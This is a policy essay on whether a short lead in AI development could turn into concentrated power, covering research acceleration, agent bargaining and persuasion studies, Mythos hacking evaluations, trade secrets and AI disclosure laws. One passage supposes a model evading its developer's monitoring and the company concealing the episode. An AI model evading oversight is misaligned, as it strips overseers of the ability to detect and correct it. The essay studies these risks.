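Measuring these lags in months assumes that a month of progress is worth about the same to everyone. Cotra argues that this could stop being true. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have vastly more powerful systems than its competitors, because far more progress would fit into those months. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this, but stresses that it depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it starts speeding up its own development.

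Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its research suddenly becomes ten times faster. The follower, still working at the old speed, takes three months to reach the level where the leader sped up. By then the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If the follower now speeds up tenfold as well, it stays 30 months behind in capability but only three months behind on the calendar.

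The result changes a great deal if the follower speeds up at a different time. Let $\tau$ be the original lead in months, $a$ the factor by which research accelerates, and $s$ the number of months between the leader's acceleration and the follower's. Once both are running at the faster speed, the capability gap, in months of progress at the old rate, is

$$G=\tau+(a-1)s$$

and the follower needs $G/a$ months to reach the leader's current level. With $\tau=3$ and $a=10$:

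| Follower speeds up | Capability gap, in months of old progress | Lag on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 3 | 9 days |
| 1 month later | 12 | 1.2 months |
| 3 months later | 30 | 3 months |
| 6 months later | 57 | 5.7 months |

In the top row, acceleration almost wipes out the lead. This could happen if the leader sells the model that does the research, because rivals can then use it too. Some Google DeepMind employees already had permission to use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower moves towards the lower rows. This is one reason Cotra wants companies to sell any model they use internally.

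The arithmetic is crude because real research would not jump to ten times its speed overnight, and two companies with equally good AI could accelerate by different amounts if one had more chips. Thirty months of progress may also be a smaller advantage than it sounds if the later months bring only small improvements on the tasks that matter for power. Even so, the table shows that Cotra's argument requires both a large speed-up and a follower that can't accelerate early.

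The timing condition from the previous section requires a group to use its advantage before others catch up. In Cotra's scenario the group gets no extra time, since the follower is still three months behind. But a group with much stronger AI might need much less time, which would make the condition easier to meet.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration in the company's AI research. A Russian account, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), says the assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. It reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. It also reports that Google DeepMind's index of progress, built from 92 tests,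 had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before.

That is about 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the company attributes Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute. The data are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none, though a tenfold speed-up would have been obvious. If the 30% were real and entirely due to AI, a three-month lead would be equivalent to 3.9 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 30 months under a tenfold speed-up.

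Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave an interview to the *Financial Times* at the end of November. He attributed faster releases and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors, but gave no details of how this worked. According to Xataka, he also named other causes, including bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier, and insisted that there had been no big sudden change.

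Both statements can be true, because AI may do a large part of the work on each new model while the remaining problems get harder, so that overall progress barely speeds up. Some of the models he was praising also came out after the October report. Both sources had an interest in their conclusions. Investors had just reacted badly to the AI spending of Google's parent company, and a finding of rapid acceleration would have forced the lab to rate its own risks higher. The report is better evidence because it contains measurements, but the pace may have changed since October.

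In April, Anthropic reported that its own index of AI capability had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as before, depending on where the analysts split the data. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to advances by human researchers, whom it interviewed, but says it cannot publish the details. Staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles the overall pace of progress, because promising ideas still need compute to test at scale, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much help from AI. If the pace did double, a developer with a three-month lead would be ahead by what used to be six months of progress.

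This is Anthropic's own estimate for a model that is now eight months old, and the company was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself proved overstated when colleagues checked them. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Expectations about automating AI research are well ahead of what has been measured. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in the autumn that full recursive self-improvement was 3 to 12 months away. In a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, industry leaders said that the top companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict. Experts outside the companies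 disagree about what today's use of AI in research shows. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 workshop, describes some who see the start of full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. No published measurement shows that Cotra's scenario has begun, but these measurements would detect it only after it had started.

### Making a lead last, and losing it

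A leading developer that expects rivals to catch up could use its lead to get something they can't copy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems that do research to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a two-year competition case would span 20 years' worth of new technology, and by its end the developer might have turned a temporary lead into a lasting one.

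Chips are the most obvious thing for a leading developer to buy. A better model brings in more money, which pays for more chips, and these remain useful after rivals have copied the model. When supply is short, the leader's order also leaves fewer chips for everyone else. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that memory chips were the current shortage and that it would "probably be something else tomorrow". But chipmakers have a good reason to keep several large customers, since a single dominant one could dictate prices.

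The same reasoning applies to energy, land and factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse extend it to races to claim resources in space. Whoever first reached those resources with automated industry might keep growing while no longer needing a technical lead. This scenario is much more speculative than one in which a leader buys chips. More practically, MacAskill and Moorhouse advise spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, so that no temporary leader can monopolise what everyone needs.

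A leader can also hold rivals back. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 covered distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. At first they switched such requests to an older model without telling the user. Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A company can restrict its own customers this way, but stopping a competitor from buying chips takes government action, such as export controls. A company that wants a lasting lead may therefore need officials on its side.

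A follower can distill a stronger model, or use it to speed up its own research, only if it can query that model, so keeping the model internal blocks both. Theft and staff departures are harder to stop. Someone who steals a model's weights catches up with that model at once, and researchers who change jobs take with them what they know about which ideas worked. In 2026 the Nobel laureate John Jumper and two colleagues left Google for Anthropic, according to Turing Post, and The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that both of Gemini's co-leads left for a startup in August. Such moves don't always help followers, since a leader can also hire its rivals' best people.

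Hassabis said that commercial pressure now keeps labs from sharing research they might once have published, which leaves followers less to imitate. This slows everyone down but probably slows followers more. However, a leader that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it, and must find another way to pay for the chips that would make its lead last.

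## What a stronger system gains its user in tests and in use

A lead of a few months brings power only if the better system can get its user something that a slightly worse one could not. When researchers tested this, the better model had a modest advantage in bargaining and a clear one in hacking. In persuasion, the developer's training methods and the user's instructions can matter more than the model's size.

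### Bargaining between unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up for staff in its San Francisco office in December 2025, in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. Each of 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents had $100 each to spend. They posted offers and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without asking their owners for approval.

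Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and Anthropic kept this secret until the end. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people swapped their goods after it. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was about $20, so the better agent gained its user 12% or 13% of the price, whether buying or selling. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The averages include only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate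 the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance, so some may have sensed a difference that the experiment was too small to detect. But they could also see the results of all four runs when they answered. In a real market people see only their own deals, which should make a disadvantage even harder to spot.

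An earlier study of consumer bargaining, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), also found that larger models negotiated better. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the discounts won by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6%.

The stronger model does not always get the better deal, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. When both models came from the same company, swapping which side had the stronger one moved the profit split by roughly 17 percentage points. When they came from different companies, capability poorly predicted the split. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' flagships,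 while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

Weak models made the more basic mistake of agreeing to contracts that lost money for one of the parties. The least capable models did this in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did. A program that checks every contract for a loss could prevent most of the damage and is much cheaper than a frontier model.

Most of the variation in who got what came from patience. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's classic model, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. If the first side keeps a fraction $\delta_1$ of the value after each round and the second keeps $\delta_2$, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

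$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

In a simple bargaining game, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value to each of them with every round of delay. If both sides keep 90% of the value each round, the side that offers first gets 53%. If the second side keeps only 80%, the first side gets 71%, although neither has become better at negotiating. Liang and Xu's game is more complicated because the buyer has private information, but the patience written into the agents' prompts still explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. An agent's owner can choose how patient the agent is, regardless of how much delay actually hurts the owner.

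In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The two findings may be compatible, since an agent can bargain aggressively in tone and still accept the first decent offer. Other evidence indicates that prompts matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with about 120,000 negotiations in which entrants wrote and refined their agents' prompts, and Liang and Xu cite such a competition as evidence that prompt strategy is a central driver of results.

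All of these gains fall between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Opus could get a good price for a broken bike, but only from someone who already had a use for it. The results therefore provide little evidence about leverage. Anthropic's employees could refuse any deal and lose almost nothing. A ministry with a single supplier has a much worse alternative to agreement, so a skilled negotiator could win more from it, but nobody has run that experiment. Success in one-to-one bargaining also may not carry over to a crowded market. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals when rival agents competed for the same scarce demand.

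### Persuasion: the model, its training and its instructions

Unlike bargaining for better terms, persuasion can change what people want. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

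To separate the size of a model from the training that developers add later, the researchers took open models of very different sizes and gave them all the same conversational training. Larger ones were more persuasive. Across all the models in the study, $k$ times as much training compute added about

$$1.59\times\log_{10}k$$

percentage points. A developer that used three times as much compute as its rival could therefore expect to gain about 0.8 points. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable relationship with size at all.

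Several cheaper changes had effects at least as large as a tenfold increase in compute:

| Change | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
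| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |

For the fourth row, the researchers trained one model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with little compute could build a highly persuasive system. But the model that scored the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so someone without access to a comparable model might not do as well.

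Newer models show the same mixture of influences. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States and measured the share who supported a policy after a conversation. On immigration, the models moved that share by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. In the second of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at about 19 points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, at 12.

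A user's instructions could matter more than that difference between companies. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20 points when Chen and colleagues told it only to persuade, but by 11 when they told it to rely on information. Telling Claude to rely on information raised its effect from 17 to 20 points. These estimates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the results contradict the idea that one prompt works best for every model. A campaign using the best model could easily lose its advantage by choosing the wrong prompt.

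The gap between having an AI system and having none is easier to see. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win bonuses. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

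Speed seems to account for most of this advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Most current language models can write quickly, so a campaign probably doesn't need the best one to benefit. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

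The effects faded, though the rates are hard to compare across experiments. One month after the 2025 conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test with real money, AI got people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than a control group gave, while professional canvassers got 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect either effect on a new donation decision.

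Support that later fades may still be enough for someone who needs it on a particular day, such as the day of a vote. To keep that support, they would have to continue talking to people, which favours whoever already has the public's attention. In the 2026 experiments on attitudes, paid participants spent a median of 14 minutes with the persuaders, but most voters would not choose to spend that long with a campaign's chatbot.

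None of these experiments had two AI systems argue opposite sides with the same person, so none measured how much the better of two rival models would help its user. If both sides used the same model, the advantage could go to its supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier could decide which positions the model will argue for. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models almost never refused, at least on immigration and the minimum wage, but a supplier could change that for all its users at once.

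### Hacking and the lead of Claude Mythos

Differences between models have been larger in hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

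By early May, GPT-5.5 seemed to have almost caught up with the early version of Mythos that the institute had tested. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which raised GPT-5.5's count to three. The later version also took over a second network that no previous model had taken over.

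Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put this later version of Mythos, which Anthropic's partners received, seven months ahead of the previous trend. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The 90% intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. The difference between the models was hard to see at first, partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

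The simulated networks were easier targets than most of the important real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

An attacker also needs separate skills to find a weakness in a program and to work out how to exploit it, for instance to run their own code on someone else's computer. Epoch AI found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, but was less sure that the same was true of finding them.

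Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

This was partly because they were looking much harder. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos then found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one program, and it is unusually well checked, but this result suggests that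 Mythos was not finding a whole class of flaws that earlier systems missed.

The severity ratings may also be too high. Anthropic separately used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and had people, mostly from outside security firms, check 1,752 of the flaws it rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. At that rate, a count of 10,000 would fall to about 6,200. However, the partners may have removed errors before reporting their totals, and 6,200 serious flaws would still be remarkable for one month.

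### From finding a flaw to gaining from it

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone confirms that it is real, tells the program's maintainers, writes a fix and gets users to install it. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and in May some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

They were still behind in the autumn. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) covers flaws of every severity that any Claude model has found in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight of those reported. It may have missed some fixes, but it also had many possible flaws that nobody had checked yet.

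Organisations that control their own code can fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and companies using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. How fast flaws are fixed depends heavily on who owns the software and how many people they can assign to it. Institutions that are slow to fix flaws would help a group with exceptional AI, because its targets would stay vulnerable for longer, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutions to limit what such a group can do.

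Attackers also need fewer successes than defenders. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and its owner has a 99% chance of fixing each one in time. If those chances are independent, the probability of fixing them all is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

so at least one will probably remain. A single flaw is often not enough to get through a system with several layers of protection, though, and the attacker would still have to find the right one.

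To gain political power by breaking into computer systems, a group would need access to something that mattered, such as an opponent's messages or a military network, and would have to use it to win obedience or a concession. Blackmailers who threaten to break into a system alert its owner to look for the flaw. Stolen secrets are more useful to them, because fixing the flaw does not make the information secret again. Disruption might be enough for plotters who need an army's communications to fail for one night, but they would still need people or machines ready to act during the outage.

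The advantage is also unlikely to last. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Those models will let more people attack, but also let more defenders find and fix the vulnerabilities that an attacker was saving for later.

Leverage over defenders may be easier to get, and it doesn't require breaking into anything. A bank or power company that expects attackers to soon have strong AI has good reason to want the strongest model before they do, so it depends on whoever decides who gets that model. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 gave such defenders an alternative, which should have weakened Anthropic's leverage over them. Neither the hacking tests nor the counts of flaws show whether Anthropic could have got anything beyond the usual terms of a partnership in return for access.

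### Little evidence on strategic planning

The simulated attacks, which the AI Security Institute says require sustained planning, come closest to testing whether a stronger model makes better long-term plans. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by how long a task takes a human expert. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But the longest task behind the estimate takes an expert 12 hours, the goals are fixed, and no opponent adapts to what the model does.

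In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments, which do include an opponent, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay lost them 21% to 34% of the best possible joint profit, depending on how heavily the experimenters penalized waiting. Flagship models got more total value from their deals than weaker models did but took even longer to reach them. This is evidence of some strategic skill in a game whose rules and payoffs the agents knew in advance.

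A political plan may take years to carry out, and the planner has to guess how judges, generals and voters will react. None of these experiments tested whether a model could forecast such reactions or whether its advice helped anyone gain office or influence. They therefore don't show how much a leader would gain from exclusive access when seeking advice on how to place loyal AI systems throughout a government, which Davidson considered the most obvious use of such access.

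## Trade secrets and systems the public does not know about

Outsiders could run the tests described above only on models that a developer had released or agreed to share. For everything else, they rely on what the developer tells them, and the law allows the developer to withhold a great deal.

### What a developer can hide, and who knows

| Secret | Who inside is likely to know | What outsiders can work out |
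|---|---|---|
| Weights | Many staff can query the model, but only a few infrastructure and security engineers can copy the file | Little, though rivals can imitate a model's answers once it is on sale |
| Training methods | Researchers know their own part, and a few research leads know the whole recipe | Some, from papers and from staff who change jobs |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Testing teams and top executives, then most technical staff if they use the model at work | Almost nothing before release |
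| Use of compute | Executives, finance staff and the people who schedule jobs | Rough totals, but rarely the purpose |
| Discoveries the models make | Perhaps only the person who set the task, and a manager | Nothing, unless a product gives the discovery away |

The middle column is an inference from how such companies work, since they do not publish their access lists. The last row matters most for power, because the group that knows could be tiny. A large research project normally has dozens of witnesses. Forethought points out that AI systems could develop weapons without any human workers who might report it, and the same is true of any project that AI can carry out from start to finish. Computer logs would remain, but the people hiding the project might also control them.

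### The legal test for a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Most American states and the European Union use nearly the same test. Nobody registers a trade secret, so a claim may go unexamined until a dispute reaches a judge.

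Model weights easily qualify as trade secrets if the developer guards them. The test scores of an unreleased model probably qualify too, because a rival could use them to time its own release. An embarrassing fact is harder to classify. If a model evaded its developer's monitoring, hiding the episode would protect the company's reputation, but the legal question is whether competitors could gain from knowing about it. The company's lawyers might argue that they could, because the details reveal how it trains and monitors its models.

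Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but it doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently or taking apart a product it has bought. Researchers who change jobs may use their general skill but not their old employer's specific secrets, though the two are difficult to separate in practice.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it for 20 years from the filing date. A trade secret can last indefinitely but loses its protection once it becomes generally known. AI makes secrecy more attractive, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. If a model made a discovery with no significant human contribution, its developer may be unable to patent it in the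 United States.

The state controls a separate system for classified information. A 2009 executive order lets American officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its release could damage national security. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. A company is free to publish its own trade secrets, but a contractor that reveals classified work may commit a crime. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can also order patent applicants to keep some private inventions secret.

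### How secrecy creates leverage

When a developer keeps a training method secret, rivals cannot copy it, so alternatives take longer to reach the market and customers stay dependent on the developer. This is the most ordinary effect of secrecy, and trade-secret law exists partly to allow it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while officials check what they say. But if a developer says that a proposed rule would delay an important defence against hacking, officials who cannot examine the model can neither confirm nor dismiss the claim, and may give way to be safe. Independent tests can considerably change what officials know about a model, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 did, but CAISI could run those tests only because it had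 access to the model.

Voters and legislators cannot respond to a system they have never heard of. Secrecy therefore affects the timing condition given earlier, in which a group must use its advantage before others intervene. If outsiders take $d$ months to learn of the system and $r$ months to act once they know,

$$t_{\text{intervene}}=d+r$$

so a legislature that needs a year to pass a law would take 20 months if the developer kept the system hidden for the first eight.

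The few people who know about a secret system also gain leverage over their superiors. A chief executive who wants to keep a project small comes to depend on the two or three engineers who understand it, and a president may depend on the only adviser allowed to see the results. Replacing any of these people would mean telling someone else the secret.

A developer can't use a completely secret system to bargain for a concession, because the other side must believe that the developer has something worth giving or withholding. The developer might show a minister what its model can do while hiding how the model works and how far ahead it is. The minister would then know more than the legislature that is supposed to supervise the ministry, and both the minister and the developer may prefer that.

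### Selling, publishing or using a discovery

Suppose an unreleased model finds a cheaper way to make a battery material, and the developer could earn $600 million a year from the process while nobody else has it. Let $v$ be that yearly profit and $h$ the rate at which others find the process or learn of it through a leak. The developer can expect to have the process to itself for $1/h$ years, so the secret is worth about $v/h$, ignoring interest. If $h$ is 0.25 a year, the expected time is four years and the secret is worth about $2.4 billion.

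If the developer sells access to the model, customers can ask it the same question. Say that this raises the rate to $h'=1$, which leaves one year and $600 million. Selling access has cost the developer $1.8 billion, so it pays only if the profit $m$ from selling the model is larger:

$$m>v\left(\frac{1}{h}-\frac{1}{h'}\right)$$

A leading developer could meet that threshold fairly easily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, and a battery material worth $600 million a year would not cover that. Private use becomes attractive when a discovery is worth far more, or when others are very unlikely to find it.

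Publishing would win the developer prestige and help it recruit. With a patent, it could also charge for the process. If five manufacturers each paid $100 million a year, the developer would earn $10 billion over 20 years, although a better process would probably appear well before then. Without a human inventor, the developer could not get a patent in the United States or earn that income there, so secrecy would look much better than publication.

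The developer could also sell the model but block questions about battery chemistry, and so earn $m$ while keeping $h$ low. Anthropic's Fable 5 already diverted some requests for safety reasons, and customers would find it hard to tell a safety block from a commercial one. No developer is known to have used a block to hide a discovery.

A developer probably has the most reason to withhold discoveries about AI itself. A better training method needs no factory, runs on chips the developer already uses, and never appears in a product that a rival could take apart. It also improves the next model, so a single year's profit doesn't reflect its full value.

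A calculation of financial gain also leaves out political uses. A list of unknown flaws in ministries' software would lose its value to an attacker once the developer published it and the ministries fixed the flaws. Using the list secretly might bring influence but very little money, at the risk of prison. An unusually accurate forecast of how legislators will vote could also bring influence, and it would be legal to keep secret.

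### What developers must tell officials about internal use

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but a December 2025 executive order seeking a uniform national policy threatens it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce that act from 2 August 2026, or a year later for older models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

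| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials get on internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | A full report on the model, including its use in developing other models |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that officials accept | By the time the model goes on the market |
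| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Can the developer withhold trade secrets from officials? | The redaction rule covers only published documents, but the developer writes the summary | The same | No; it may redact only what national security law requires |
| What the public sees | None of the summaries | None of the summaries | A shortened report where necessary, without sensitive commercial information |

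Both American laws apply these duties to developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and a report on each new model they deploy. But AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no public report. The statute also doesn't set a standard for the assessments. A developer must follow its own framework, but it will have little to summarise if that framework requires little assessment.

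An earlier version of SB 53 included a duty to publish assessments of internal use, according to the outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that legislators later made these assessments confidential and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, among other changes meant to address opposition.

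The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack or extortion that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An executive who directed a model to hack an opponent's computers would be supervising it, so the attack would seem to fall outside that part of the definition, though it would still be a crime. Using a secret model to out-negotiate a ministry would fall outside the whole definition. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Federal officials could therefore have a secret model that California's officials would learn nothing about.

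The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definition but is stronger in some other ways. The office may share the summaries about internal use with other government bodies, whereas California's sharing provision mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a privately held developer must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of it. This helps officials see who might control a model, but the disclosure would leave out a chief executive who owns less than 5%.

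Signatories of the EU code give officials much more detail. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe, in general terms, the methods they plan to use over the next six months and how their future models may differ. They must also report material changes in the risk landscape, such as a new architecture that greatly improves capabilities. These disclosures could alert officials to some private AI discoveries, though not to the battery process. The examples that signatories must draw on when listing possible risks include "risks from concentration of power".

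Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during internal use, but they don't have to submit the full report until the model goes on the market. The AI Act's recitals also exempt some purely internal uses from the duties on models. California's quarterly summaries can arrive sooner, but a model that staff start using the day after one summary may not appear in another for three months. If the period of internal use before release is as short as it was with Mythos, most of it could easily have passed by the time a summary arrives.

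On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law and the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, the auditor must have access to unredacted versions of what the developer publishes (WSGR Data Advisor). But the state receives the audit report only after the developer has made any permitted redactions, including for trade secrets (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor, whom the developer pays, may therefore see more than state officials do.

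### How a court treated secrets given to a regulator

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered what a government may do with secrets that a company has handed over. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency so it could sell pesticides. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to use one company's data when assessing another company's product, and to disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

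The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected it. From then until the end of September 1978, the law protected data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the agency violated that protection and destroyed the data's value, the government would have to pay compensation, but Monsanto could not get an order stopping the agency. After September 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell, so there was no taking.

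A legislature can therefore require companies to disclose a great deal if it states its terms in advance and gives them something in return, but courts have set limits. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and said *Monsanto* was different because it concerned hazardous products.

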